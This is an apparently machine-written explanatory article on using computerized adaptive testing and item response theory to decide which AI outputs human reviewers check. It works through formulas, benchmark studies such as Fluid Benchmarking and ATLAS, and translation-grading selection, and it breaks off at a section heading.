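# Adaptive testing methods for allocating scarce human attention in AI oversight

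## Scarce human reviewers and the basics of adaptive testing

In computerized adaptive testing (CAT), a computer chooses each question based on the test-taker's previous answers. A student who answers well gets harder questions, a student who struggles gets easier ones, and both can usually finish sooner than they would on a fixed test. CAT uses item response theory (IRT), a statistical framework that predicts each response from a trait of the test-taker and properties of the question. Both come from educational and psychological measurement, but they are relevant to AI oversight because it also involves choosing what to examine. AI systems produce far more answers, scores and actions than anyone can read, so somebody has to decide which ones a person reviews.

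Massachusetts ran into this problem in 2025 with its statewide school tests, the MCAS. A computer program gives each essay a first score. Under the rules in *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays*, from the state education department (DESE), trained people then re-read 10% of the essays from grades 3 to 8 and score every essay from grade 10. A technical fault that year left about 1,400 of roughly 750,000 essays with wrong scores, according to Boston.com's *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025). A teacher in the city of Lowell noticed that some scores did not match the essays, and the district's assistant superintendent, Wendy Crocker-Roberge, re-scored one of them, raising it from zero to six points out of seven. Fewer than one essay in 500 was affected, so if the faults fell evenly, a random tenth of all the essays would have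 included about 140 wrong scores among 75,000, and many scorers would have seen one or none. Crocker-Roberge suggested that a tenth may be too small a share for high-stakes results. Possible remedies include having people read more essays and choosing better which ones they read.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, also requires that high-risk AI systems allow people to oversee them effectively. This duty begins in December 2027 for the first group of systems, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

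Checking every output works poorly even when there are few of them. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan et al., 2025) describes four small workshops in which experts in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of two exercises, with 41 student answers to each. That left under 15 seconds per answer. Participants often went through the tests one by one and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about checking borderline grades or places where the AI was likely to be wrong. They also liked concentrating on tests that were easy and pleasant to grade, which is a fair reason not to let reviewers' preferences decide what gets checked.

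### What an oversight query is for

An oversight query here means one use of a human reviewer's time to judge an AI system's output, answer or action. An organisation's review budget is the number of queries, or hours of review, it has available. How it should use that budget depends on what it wants to know.

Suppose Massachusetts could pay for 1,000 extra readings. It might want to estimate a trait, such as how good its scoring program is in general, perhaps to compare it with a rival's. The useful essays are those that good programs score correctly and poor ones do not, so there is little point in reading an essay that any program would get right.

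The department might instead want to certify that fewer than 0.5% of this year's scores are wrong. Checking only deliberately tricky essays would then be misleading, because their error rate could be far above the overall rate. The essays checked need a known statistical relationship to the full year's essays. The simplest way to get this is to draw them at random, though some certification methods combine a random sample with cheap scores from an AI judge, an AI model that scores the outputs of AI systems.

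The department might instead want to find the child who got zero for a six-point essay. The best essay for a person to read is then the one whose score is most likely to be badly wrong, even if the department learns nothing new about the program from it.

Psychometricians, the statisticians of mental testing, developed adaptive testing to estimate traits. Examiners also use it to pass or fail candidates. This resembles certification, but a pass places the candidate's ability above a cut-off on a scale without counting the mistakes in the candidate's later work.

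### From answers to ability

The percentage of right answers depends on the difficulty of the test as well as on the test-taker. A system that passes 70% of easy prompts may well be weaker than one that passes 50% of hard ones, and if a reviewer picks different prompts for each system, the two percentages are not comparable. Item response theory (IRT) avoids this problem by placing test-takers and items on one scale. An item is one question, prompt or task on which somebody scores a system's response. The unobserved trait that IRT estimates is called ability, though in oversight it may be a tendency, such as refusing harmful requests, rather than a skill.

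The two-parameter logistic model gives the probability P that a test-taker passes an item:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the test-taker's ability, and b is the item's difficulty, the ability level at which a test-taker has an even chance of passing. The item's discrimination, a, sets how sharply the chance of passing rises with ability. The function exp raises the constant e, about 2.718, to the power in the brackets. The formula turns any gap between ability and difficulty into a number P between 0 and 1. When θ equals b, the exponent is zero, exp(0) is 1, and P is one half.

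Suppose a test item asks a medical chatbot whether two drugs are safe together, and a pharmacist marks the answer. The item has difficulty b = 1 and discrimination a = 1.5. For a chatbot of ability θ = 0.5, a(θ − b) is −0.75, so P = 1 / (1 + exp(0.75)) = 1 / 3.12, or about 0.32. For a chatbot of ability 2, a(θ − b) is 1.5, so P = 1 / (1 + exp(−1.5)) = 1 / 1.22, or about 0.82. If a second item had the same difficulty but a discrimination of 0.5, the two chatbots' chances would be 0.44 and 0.62. The pharmacist would learn much less from the second item, though it would take just as long to mark.

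These are probabilities, and one answer is weak evidence. Harris (1989), in *Comparison of 1-, 2-, and 3-Parameter IRT Models*, a teaching module, used simulated examinees whose true abilities were known. One with an ability of −0.47 had a 39% chance on a particular item and got it right; another, at 0.64, had a 64% chance and got it wrong. Harris also describes two sister models. The one-parameter or Rasch model gives every item the same discrimination. The three-parameter model adds a floor below which the chance of passing never falls, since even a hopeless candidate can guess at multiple choice. Where the test-taker has to write an answer, the floor can sit near zero, so the two-parameter model is a reasonable start for outputs that people judge. (Harris puts a constant of 1.7 in front of a, an older convention. Anyone who borrows discrimination values from such a source has to multiply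 them by 1.7 before using the formula above.)

The zero point of the scale is a convention too. Analysts usually set the average ability of some reference group to 0 and its standard deviation to 1, so most values fall between −3 and 3. An ability of 1.6 then means 1.6 standard deviations above that group's average, as *Position* (Zhuang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explains in its case for testing AI systems the way examiners test people. This matters for safety because a system can score well above the average of a group that behaves badly, and nobody could tell that from the number alone.

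### Calibration, and what the model takes for granted

Test developers have to estimate a and b from the responses of earlier test-takers, a process called calibration. Because those test-takers' abilities are also unknown, LOGIST, a widely used computer program of the 1980s, alternated between estimating abilities and estimating item properties until the values settled. Calibration requires many examinees, and Harris gives a minimum of about 1,000 for LOGIST and about 200 for a program that fitted only the Rasch model. Weiss and Şahin (2024) warn in *Computerized Adaptive Testing* that a testing programme with fewer than about 300 examinees may be unable to keep an adaptive test supplied with new items.

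Those figures are daunting for an oversight team. The earlier test-takers would be other AI systems, or other versions of the same one, and each response would need a verdict. A bank of 200 items with 300 responses to each would require 60,000 verdicts before the first adaptive test begins. If people have to supply them all, this preparation will use a lot of the reviewer time that adaptive testing is meant to save.

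Rare failures make this problem worse. LOGIST could not estimate anything for an item that every examinee passed, and the usual maximum-likelihood method, which finds the ability that makes the observed answers most probable, has no finite estimate for a test-taker who passes every item. This seldom happens in school exams, because a decent exam produces plenty of wrong answers, but someone who checks whether well-behaved chatbots refuse dangerous requests may see almost nothing but passes. Methods that start from a prior guess about ability still give a finite estimate in such cases, but it depends heavily on that guess.

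The model also makes assumptions, the strongest being that a single trait underlies all the responses. Harris calls this assumption "seldom, if ever, met in realistic testing situations". Examiners accept it as an approximation, which works well enough when people who do better on some items of a mathematics test mostly do better on the others. We need data to learn whether AI systems that more reliably refuse to help with weapons also more reliably refuse to invent legal citations.

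The test-taker's ability also has to stay constant during the test. Zhuang and colleagues think this holds for both people and AI if the test is short and the test-taker can't learn anything new during it. They note that language models change their answers when a prompt is reordered or contains a small spelling error, and they treat these changes as noise around a fixed ability. That seems reasonable for a model with frozen weights, at least within one session, but the assumption is much less safe for an agent that keeps notes from one task to the next.

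Finally, answers must be independent given ability, meaning that once θ is known, the result on one item does not help predict the result on another. This lets the analyst multiply probabilities. The chatbot of ability 2 has a 0.82 chance of passing the drug item, so its chance of passing two separate items of that kind should be 0.82 × 0.82, or about 0.67. If the second item only rewords the first, the chance of passing both stays close to 0.82. An analyst who counts the second pass as new evidence will overstate how certain the estimate of the chatbot's ability is.

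### The adaptive loop

With a calibrated bank in hand, an adaptive test runs as a loop.

An adaptive test starts from a provisional estimate of the test-taker's ability. When nothing is known about the test-taker, this is usually the group average, so the first item is of medium difficulty.

The program then selects an item, usually the one with the most Fisher information, a measure of how much a response would narrow the estimate of ability. This favours discriminating items whose difficulty is near the current estimate, where a correct response is about as likely as an incorrect one.

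Each response then has to be scored. Weiss and Şahin advise test designers to use only items that a computer can score immediately and objectively, because the program needs each result before it can choose the next item. If a human reviewer needs ten minutes for each response, the program has to either wait ten minutes between items or choose several items at a time without the latest results.

After each response, the program updates its estimate of ability. In a simple example, ability can only be −1, 0 or 1, each equally likely at the start, and the first item has a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1.5. The chances of a pass at those three levels are 0.18, 0.50 and 0.82. After a pass, the program multiplies the probability of each level by the chance of a pass at that level, then rescales the results to sum to 1. The probabilities move from a third each to 0.12, 0.33 and 0.55,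 so the program chooses a harder item next. After a fail, they would be 0.55, 0.33 and 0.12, and it would choose an easier one.

The loop stops when the standard error, the expected size of the mistake in the estimate, drops below a preset limit or when the budget runs out. Test lengths can therefore differ. Weiss and Şahin give the example of an examinee who answers 30 questions while a friend finishes after 22, and they advise testers to explain the difference because it strikes people as unfair.

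Adaptive tests have the greatest advantage over fixed tests for people whose ability is far from average. A conventional test consists mostly of questions of about average difficulty. Weiss and Şahin note that it gives almost no information about people more than one standard deviation from the mean, because the questions are all too hard or all too easy for them. An adaptive test adjusts the difficulty of its questions to the test-taker. They report that this has cut test length by at least half without loss of precision, over half a century of studies.

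Adaptive testing is older than the computer. In the early twentieth century, the French psychologist Alfred Binet devised an intelligence test in which the examiner chose questions to suit each child. *Comparison of CTT and IRT*, a module from the National Council on Measurement in Education, traces the statistics behind adaptive testing to Frederic Lord's doctoral thesis, published as a monograph in 1952, followed by Allan Birnbaum's reports on logistic models in 1957 and 1958 and a book by Georg Rasch in 1960. Computerized versions began in educational and military testing in the early 1970s. The American armed forces wanted an adaptive form of their recruitment test, the CAT-ASVAB, so that they could examine candidates without having to transport them to test centres, house them and feed them.

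### From the examination hall to oversight

The parts of an exam have fairly natural counterparts in the oversight of AI.

| Examination | Oversight of an AI system |
|---|---|
| Examinee | AI system, or one version of it |
| Item | Prompt or task |
| Answer key | Human verdict on the response |
| Earlier examinees, for calibration | Other systems whose responses people have already judged |
| Examinee's time, which the test tries to save | Reviewer's time |

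The bottom row shows what each kind of test needs to save. An exam board uses adaptive testing to save candidates' time, since marking costs it almost nothing. An AI system can answer questions all night, so in AI oversight the aim is to save the time reviewers spend marking the answers.

The match is loosest in the third row because reviewers often have no fixed answer key. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, point out that fairness has several definitions that no system can satisfy all at once, so reviewers lack a clear ground truth. Essay scoring has a milder form of this problem. Massachusetts trains its scorers on each essay question and bars those who fail to score a qualifying set accurately in two attempts. These measures make verdicts more consistent but don't eliminate reviewer error, which the two-parameter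 model has no term for.

The test-taker can also change, and faster than a student can, because a developer may retrain a model overnight, possibly on items in the bank. The items were calibrated on earlier systems, so their difficulty values may be wrong for newer ones. Zhuang and colleagues stress that an item's properties often depend on the group whose responses were used to estimate them. For example, most people can easily tell whether 9.12 or 9.9 is larger, but language models have gotten this wrong. The same paper leaves open whether the principles of human testing carry over fully to AI or whether AI needs its own "Machine Psychometrics."

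The two-parameter model doesn't measure risk. It treats two items with the same a and b as interchangeable, even if failing one means a clumsy sentence and failing the other means a lethal dose. Article 14 requires oversight "commensurate with the risks", so someone has to account for risk separately, by weighting the items or by reserving part of the review budget for dangerous cases.

A more basic difficulty with live output is the lack of earlier responses to calibrate on. In the Massachusetts case, the scoring program was the test-taker and each essay was an item, but the program scored each essay only once, and no earlier programs had scored it. Standard adaptive testing suits a bank of prompts that testers give to many systems, and it does not transfer directly to outputs that each occur once unless something else, such as a model that predicts difficulty from the text, replaces the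 missing responses.

The savings that researchers report for AI also call for some caution, because they may not include reviewers' time. Zhuang and colleagues report that running one language model through all of HELM, a large collection of benchmarks, takes more than 4,000 hours of graphics-processor time, or $10,000 in fees. An adaptive test can reduce these figures sharply. But when a computer marks the answers against a stored key, going from 1,000 questions to 50 reduces machine queries without saving reviewers any time.

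Counting items overstates how much of people's time adaptive testing saves. Weiss and Şahin cite a psychiatric questionnaire of 616 items that an adaptive version cut to an average of 30, a reduction of 95%. Average testing time fell by only 81%, from 115 minutes to 22, because the average time per item rose from 11 seconds to about 44. The same may happen with reviewers if the most informative outputs are also the hardest to judge, which seems likely because the selection rule favors close calls.

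The verdicts used for calibration also count toward the total. If an adaptive test halves a 200-item review, it saves 100 verdicts per system, so it takes 600 systems to make up for the 60,000 verdicts that went into the bank. It takes far fewer when those verdicts already exist because someone needed them for another purpose, or when a source that takes less human effort can supply most of them.

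## Adaptive benchmarks: choosing the most informative next question

Developers compare language models by running them on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of questions with known answers. A benchmark can hold thousands of questions, and a developer who wants to follow a model through training has to rerun the benchmark on dozens of saved versions, or checkpoints. Benchmarks suit adaptive testing because graded answers are plentiful. A computer checks each answer against a stored key, and public leaderboards keep the results for thousands of models, which testers can use to calibrate an adaptive test.

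Fluid Benchmarking, a method from the Allen Institute for AI and two American universities, applies the adaptive loop almost unchanged to model checkpoints. It chooses each question by its Fisher information.

### How much one answer reveals

Let y be 1 if the test-taker passes an item and 0 if not. The two-parameter model gives a pass the probability P and a fail the probability 1 − P, so the logarithm of the probability of whichever answer occurs is

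y ln P + (1 − y) ln(1 − P).

As ability θ rises, P rises with slope aP(1 − P). The slope of the logarithm is therefore

y · a(1 − P) − (1 − y) · aP = a(y − P).

A steep slope means that the answer fits some abilities much better than others. Fisher information is the average of the squared slope over both possible answers. A pass has probability P and a squared slope of a²(1 − P)², while a fail has probability 1 − P and a squared slope of a²P². Hence

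I = P · a²(1 − P)² + (1 − P) · a²P² = a²P(1 − P).

The product P(1 − P) peaks at 0.25 when P is one half, so the selection rule favours items whose difficulty is near the current estimate. Information is also proportional to the square of discrimination, so doubling an item's discrimination quadruples its peak information.

If answers are independent given ability, their information adds up. *Survey of Computerized Adaptive Testing* (Zhuang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) states that, after many answers, ability estimates scatter around the true ability with a variance of one over the total information. The standard error is the square root of that variance, 1/√(sum of I), so a standard error of 0.3 requires total information of 1/0.09, or about 11.1. For a test-taker of ability 0, three kinds of item compare as follows.

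| Item | Chance of a pass | Information | Items of this kind needed for a standard error of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1, b = 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 45 |
| a = 2, b = 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.79 | 15 |
| a = 2, b = 3 | 0.002 | 0.01 | over 1,100 |

The item with difficulty 3 discriminates as sharply as the one with difficulty 0.5, but a test-taker of ability 0 almost always fails it, so the answer provides almost no information about their ability. Halving the standard error to 0.15 quadruples every count in the last column.

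### What Fluid Benchmarking gained

*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) calibrated its items on results for 102 language models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public record of results on six benchmarks. Two of the benchmarks cover common sense, and the others cover science questions, arithmetic problems, general knowledge and common misconceptions. The team fitted a separate two-parameter statistical model with a single trait to each benchmark. They also tried models with several traits, and one scale for all six benchmarks, but both worked less well.

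They then tested six other language models, which they had left out of the calibration along with closely related models. Each had between 61 and 94 checkpoints. For every checkpoint, the program selected items by Fisher information until it reached a set number between 10 and 500.

The random baseline drew the same number of items at random and reported the percentage correct. Another comparison also drew items at random but estimated ability with the two-parameter model, which separates the benefit of IRT scoring from the benefit of choosing items well.

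To measure validity, the team checked whether a checkpoint's rank on one benchmark predicted its rank on another that tests the same capability. A rank distance of 20 means the prediction was off by 20 places on average. To measure precision, they summed all the rises and falls in a model's score during training and divided the total by its net change. A steady climb scores about 1, and a jagged one scores far higher.

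| Measure (lower is better) | Method | 10 items | 50 items | 100 items | 500 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank distance | Random items, percentage correct | 20.0 | 15.2 | 16.9 | 9.1 |
| | Random items, IRT ability | 14.1 | 11.1 | 10.6 | 8.4 |
| | Fluid Benchmarking | 10.1 | 8.8 | 8.7 | 8.3 |
| Step-to-step variation | Random items, percentage correct | 29.0 | 19.1 | 19.8 | 10.2 |
| | Random items, IRT ability | 18.2 | 15.7 | 17.8 | 10.9 |
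| | Fluid Benchmarking | 10.7 | 6.5 | 6.1 | 4.9 |

With 50 items, Fluid Benchmarking did better on both measures than 500 random items scored in the usual way. But most of the gain in validity came from the scoring. At 100 items, IRT scoring alone cut the rank distance from 16.9 to 10.6, and adaptive selection only took it down to 8.7. At 500 items, selection made almost no difference to validity. (The random baseline did worse with 100 items than with 50, so small gaps in the table may be noise.)

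Adaptive selection mattered much more for precision. At 100 items it cut the variation from 17.8 to 6.1, whereas IRT scoring had barely reduced it. Earlier methods that use IRT to pick one fixed subset for every model also help with rank distance more than with variation. One of them, tinyBenchmarks, came close to Fluid Benchmarking on rank distance with 100 items (9.8 against 8.7), but its variation was 30.5, worse than random sampling. A steadier curve makes a real change in a model easier to spot, though the scores can still be consistently wrong.

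The selection rule also tends to avoid questions with wrong answer keys. Other researchers had marked these errors in MMLU, the general-knowledge benchmark. Tests of 100 MMLU questions contained 0.75 mislabelled questions on average when the questions were chosen at random, and 0.01 when they were chosen by Fluid Benchmarking. When a key is wrong, strong models fail the question about as often as weak ones, so its estimated discrimination is low and the program skips it. This would help in oversight, but the same rule would also avoid outputs on which reviewers disagree, and some of those may most need a second look.

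### Other ways to choose the next question

Fisher information describes an item at one level of ability. After two or three answers the estimate may be far off, and the item that looks best there may be a poor choice for the test-taker's real level. Kullback–Leibler (KL) information instead measures how well an item separates two abilities that may lie far apart. If P₀ is the chance of a pass at the current estimate and P the chance at another ability, it equals

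P₀ ln(P₀/P) + (1 − P₀) ln((1 − P₀)/(1 − P)).

Suppose the current ability estimate is 0 but the true ability could well be 2, and two items both have a discrimination of 2. At ability 0, an item of difficulty 0 has more Fisher information (1.00) than an item of difficulty 1 (0.42). But the harder item distinguishes 0 from 2 better, with KL information of 1.52 against 1.32. The full KL criterion adds up such comparisons over a range around the estimate. In a common version, the range is ±3/√t after t answers, so it narrows from ±3 after the first answer to ±0.5 after the 36th. Han (2018), in *Components of the item selection algorithm in computerized adaptive testing*, reports that KL information often reduced errors in tests of fewer than 30 items and in the early stages of longer ones.

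Another approach uses the whole probability distribution over abilities. For each candidate item, the program calculates the variance of that distribution after a pass and after a fail, then averages the two, weighted by the probability of each result. It picks the item with the lowest expected variance. In the earlier example, ability could be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, which gives a variance of 0.67. An item of difficulty 0 and discrimination 1.5 lowers the expected variance to 0.49, while an equally discriminating item of difficulty 1 lowers it only to 0.54, so the program picks the easier one. This method takes more computing than Fisher information, but it suits short tests, in which the starting guess still affects the estimate.

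When a test measures several traits at once, as a safety benchmark may do without its designers intending it, information becomes a matrix with a row and a column for each trait. D-optimal selection picks the item that most increases this matrix's determinant, which shrinks the region of plausible trait combinations as much as possible. Suppose a test has 8 units of information on honesty and 2 on refusal, with no overlap. Another unit on honesty would raise the determinant from 16 to 18, while another on refusal would raise it to 24, so the rule selects a refusal question. This makes sense if every trait matters, but if only one does, the rule uses up questions on the others.

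All these rules are greedy, meaning they choose the best next question without considering the ones after it. *Item Response Theory* (2021), a statistical overview, explains that exact planning is infeasible because there are too many possible tests. Even a bank of 57 items allows about 44 trillion combinations of ten items and their results.

*Deep Computerized Adaptive Testing* (Li, Gibbons and Ročková, 2025) approximated such planning with reinforcement learning. The program trained on simulated test-takers and lost a point for each question until the variance of the target traits fell below 0.16, so it learned which choices lead to short tests. In a simulation with three target traits, it needed 22.4 questions on average, compared with 25.8 for the best greedy rule and about 37 for two rules based on KL information. On the real answers of 730 people to a test of cognitive function, it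 needed 11.1 questions compared with 14.2, and on school test data from Massachusetts it needed 20 compared with nearly 26.

Saving three to six questions per test is worthwhile if each one takes up a person's time, and training the program for the cognitive test took only about a day on one graphics processor. The same paper also proves that, under certain conditions, a greedy rule achieves at least half the value of the best possible plan, which limits how much planning can add. These conditions plausibly hold when the aim is to reduce uncertainty throughout a fixed-length test, but are unlikely to hold when the aim is to finish as soon as possible. Planning can therefore help most in tests that stop once they are precise enough.

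### When to stop

Stopping after a fixed number of questions makes the workload predictable, but measures some test-takers more precisely than others. Stopping once the standard error falls below a set limit gives similar precision for each test-taker, but the number of questions varies. Hofmann and colleagues tried this second rule with one model on HellaSwag, a common-sense benchmark. They set the limit at the average gap in ability between neighbouring models on the leaderboard. The test needed about 20 questions early in the model's training and more than 80 midway through.

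When a test measures several traits, the tester has to decide which errors matter. *Globally-Optimal Greedy Experiment Selection for Active Sequential Estimation* (2024) gives one rule for stopping when the trait estimates are precise enough as a group, and another for stopping when a single quantity computed from them, such as a weighted average, is precise enough.

A pass-or-fail decision requires less information than a precise ability estimate, because nobody has to know how far a system is above the cut-off if it is clearly above it. The sequential probability ratio test compares how probable the system's answers would be if its ability were just above the cut-off with how probable they would be if it were just below, and stops when one probability is sufficiently higher than the other. The test has no maximum length, and *Modern Sequential Analysis and its Applications to Computerized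 Adaptive Testing* (2011) warns that cutting it short often raises its error rates substantially. Han notes that a fixed test built to be most informative at the cut-off can be more efficient than adaptive selection for this kind of decision.

Savings that people attribute to adaptive selection can also come from stopping early. *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 38 language models with a bank of 2,815 Chinese medical exam questions, calibrated on more than 40,000 students. The adaptive tests stopped at a standard error of 0.3 and used 37 questions on average, or 1.3% of the bank. Their ability estimates correlated at 0.988 with those from the full bank. In the paper's simulations, reaching a standard error of 0.316 took 58 adaptively chosen questions or 89 random ones, so random selection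 cut the test by 97% and adaptive selection by 98%. Adaptive selection therefore needed about a third fewer questions than random selection for the same precision, which is the fairer comparison for an oversight team that could never have checked everything.

With a precision threshold, the number of questions needed also depends on the bank. The hardest question in the medical bank had a difficulty of 1.44. OpenAI's o1 had an ability of about 2.4, so nearly every question was easy for it, and it needed 73 questions, while models of about average ability needed 23 or 24. If people marked the answers, the strongest systems would take the most reviewer time, so an overall cap on the number of questions would be prudent.

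### ATLAS and the check on the model

Every standard error in these studies comes from a fitted model and is only as reliable as the fit. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, took more care over the fit than most. Their system, ATLAS, uses the three-parameter model, which allows for lucky guesses, and covers five of the six benchmarks in the Fluid Benchmarking study. They calibrated each benchmark on between 3,467 and 4,680 models and tested ATLAS on several hundred others. They first removed items that more than 95% of models passed and items that hardly separated strong models from weak ones. ATLAS picks at random among the five most informative items to avoid overusing the best ones. It stops when the standard error reaches a set threshold (0.1, 0.2 or 0.3), with a minimum of 30 items and a maximum of 500.

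The fit checks compare predicted with observed results for single items and pairs of items, and an index called the RMSEA summarises the mismatch. By convention, values below 0.05 are good and those from 0.05 to 0.08 are acceptable. ATLAS scored between 0.044 and 0.069 on the five benchmarks. Metabench, an earlier method that picks fixed subsets, scored a poor 0.139 on TruthfulQA, the benchmark of common misconceptions. Pairs of items whose results stay correlated after accounting for ability would break the independence assumption, but at most about 2% of pairs on any benchmark exceeded the usual warning level for such correlation.

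The results below compare the strictest threshold, 0.1, with 100 random items. "Ability error" is the average distance from the ability estimated using the whole bank. "Percentage error" is the average distance, in percentage points, from the model's accuracy on the whole bank.

| Benchmark | Items used by ATLAS | Ability error, ATLAS | Ability error, random | Percentage error, ATLAS | Percentage error, random |
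|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 70 | 0.155 | 0.167 | 4.8 | 4.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 48 | 0.064 | 0.103 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| HellaSwag | 41 | 0.157 | 0.240 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| GSM8K | 70 | 0.150 | 0.150 | 3.9 | 2.6 |
| ARC | 89 | 0.084 | 0.183 | 3.2 | 2.9 |

ATLAS estimated ability more accurately than the random sample on four benchmarks and equally well on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic problems, always with fewer items. But the random sample gave closer estimates of the percentage of correct answers on three of the five benchmarks. On GSM8K, it did slightly better even on an index that rewards ATLAS for its shorter tests. Adaptive selection therefore helps much less with estimating how often a system is wrong than with placing it on an ability scale.

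The stopping rule also underestimated the error in the ability estimates. If a standard error of 0.1 were accurate and the errors followed a normal distribution, the average error would be about 0.08. The average error was close to this or lower on TruthfulQA and ARC, a set of science questions, but nearly twice as large on the other three benchmarks. One likely cause is that selecting highly discriminating items also tends to favor those whose discrimination the calibration has overestimated. This can happen even when the fit is good on average, so a team that relies on such a rule should sometimes compare its short tests with much longer ones. The calibration also becomes less accurate for newer models. On ARC, the ability error rose to 0.126 when the team calibrated on models released before May 2024 and tested later ones.

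### Scores between pass and fail

Summaries and translations are rarely just right or wrong. Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026), in *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, extended adaptive testing to scores anywhere between 0 and 1. They replaced the chance of a pass with an expected score μ, which follows the same curve: μ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b))). Actual scores scatter around μ in a normal distribution with variance kμ(1 − μ), where k measures how noisy the scores are. Information is then approximately

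I = μ(1 − μ)/k.

When k = 1, this is the pass-or-fail formula for a discrimination of 1. In their data k averaged roughly 0.1, so a graded score on a well-matched item gave about 2.5 units of information, compared with 0.25 for a pass or fail on the same curve. If human reviewers can grade as consistently as this, which would need testing, asking them for a mark out of ten could yield far more information per query than asking for a yes or no.

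Because the aim was to rank models, the program stops testing once every pair of neighbours in the ranking can be ordered with 95% confidence, or when the budget runs out. If two models each have a standard error of 0.2, their estimated abilities must differ by about 0.55 to meet this threshold. Clearly separated models stop receiving questions early, and the remaining budget goes to close competitors.

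The team scored 21 models in full on five datasets, using automatic measures such as word overlap with a reference text and, for one dataset, an AI judge. In each round they calibrated on 17 models and ranked the other four, with a budget equivalent to 20 items per model. The program used about 2% of the items. They measured agreement with the full ranking by Kendall's τ, which is 1 when the rankings are identical and 0 when as many pairs are in the wrong order as in the right one. The adaptive method averaged 0.75 and random sampling 0.62, which means the adaptive method put about one pair in eight in the wrong order and random sampling about one in five. A fixed subset of the most discriminating items reached 0.71 and did best on as many of the nine combinations of dataset and measure as the adaptive method. The gap between these two methods was larger for unfamiliar families of models,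 where the adaptive method averaged 0.76 and the fixed subset 0.63. On the dataset of common misconceptions, the fixed subset ranked those models in roughly reverse order.

Balkır and colleagues also report 99% accuracy on the pairs that their program ordered with confidence. It called the other 51% ties, although full scoring found only 26% to be real ties. This caution can help an overseer, since a declared tie shows where more checking is needed.

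### The case for psychometrics, and who marks the answers

In a position paper, Zhuang and colleagues argue that all AI evaluation should adopt adaptive testing methods. They say a percentage score explains very little. GPT-4o scored 85.7% on a medical benchmark, for example, and the missing 14.3% could reflect ignorance, momentary lapses or bad questions. Ability estimates account for the quality of each question, come with a margin of error and can put results from different benchmarks on one scale. Adaptive methods also help when there are too many cases to test. A medical chatbot that must handle up to three of 20 diseases at once, in five age groups and at ten levels of difficulty, faces 67,500 kinds of case. If its performance follows a pattern, testers can use a few well-chosen cases to predict the rest.

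Zhuang and colleagues expect such patterns because language models share similar designs, training methods and possibly data. ATLAS provides some support for this. It ranked models separately on two related chemistry tests, and the two rankings correlated at 0.90 when based on ability but only 0.44 when based on percentage correct. Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge that it remains a challenge to prove psychometric methods are valid for AI.

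These studies have the same limitation for human oversight as HELM. A computer scored the answers in all of them, nearly always against an existing key or reference text, so shorter tests saved only computing time and fees. Where an AI judge scored the answers, success meant agreeing with that judge's own full ranking, so the studies would not have counted the judge's systematic mistakes as errors.

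Calibration on this scale also depends on verdicts that take no human time. For HellaSwag alone, ATLAS used more than 19 million verdicts, from 3,467 models answering 5,600 items. At 30 seconds each, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 80 years to supply them. Balkır and colleagues needed far fewer, and they calculate that, compared with scoring every item for every model, their calibration saves as many verdicts as it used after about 70 models. An oversight team would more likely check a small random sample. Compared with that, calibration improves accuracy but never saves enough verdicts to make up for those it used.

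People still have to write and check the answer keys for these benchmarks, and they can already use item statistics to choose which keys to check first. Zhuang and colleagues describe a study of SQuAD, a reading test, in which the item with the most negative discrimination turned out to have a faulty answer key. Negative discrimination means that weaker models were more likely than stronger ones to be marked correct. A team with a few hours to recheck a benchmark could start with the items that have the lowest discrimination, using results that a computer has already scored.

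## Human grading of translations and summaries: choosing which outputs people read

Every year the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) compares dozens of translation systems, and people grade a sample of each system's translations. A sentence can have many good translations, so an answer key can't replace the graders. Organisers usually choose the sample at random. In *How to Select Datapoints for Efficient Human Evaluation of NLG Models?*, Zouhar, Cui and Sachan (2025) looked for samples that would rank the systems just as well with less grading.

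### Selecting texts within a budget

An item here is one source text together with every system's translation of it. Each item has a cost, the time people need to grade it, and a utility, its usefulness for ranking the systems. The aim is to get the most utility from a review budget B:

maximise Σ zₓ · Utility(x), subject to Σ zₓ · Cost(x) ≤ B,

where zₓ is 1 if people grade item x and 0 if they do not. Computer scientists call this a knapsack problem. If all items cost the same, the best choice is to sort them by utility and work down the list until the budget runs out. If costs differ, the most useful item may not be worth its price. Suppose a grader has six minutes. One text has a utility of 9 and takes all six, while two others have a utility of 5 and take three minutes each. The two shorter texts are the better choice, with a total of 10.

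Nobody knows an item's real utility before people grade it, so Zouhar and colleagues estimated it in five ways. Four of these methods use an automatic metric, a program that scores each translation.

- **Metric average** picks the items with the lowest automatic scores, which are probably the hardest.
- **Metric variance** picks items on which the scores differ most between systems.
- **Metric consistency** picks items that rank the systems in nearly the same order as the automatic scores for the whole test set.
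- **Output diversity** ignores the scores and picks items on which the systems' translations resemble each other least.
- **The IRT selector** fits an IRT model to the automatic scores, with the systems as test-takers, and picks items with the highest product of difficulty and discrimination.

The team judged a selection by comparing the ranking of systems it produced with the ranking from all the human grades. They used soft pairwise accuracy, which is calculated for two systems at a time. For each pair, a statistical test gives a p-value that is near 0 if the first system is clearly better and near 1 if the second is. The pair's score is 1 minus the difference between the p-value from all the grades and the p-value from the selected ones. If these are 0.02 and 0.10, the pair scores 0.92. If the selection reverses the order and gives 0.90 instead, the pair scores only 0.12. Swapping two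 nearly equal systems lowers the score only slightly, since p-values of 0.45 and 0.55 still give 0.90. The final figure is the average over all pairs.

### How much grading the selectors saved

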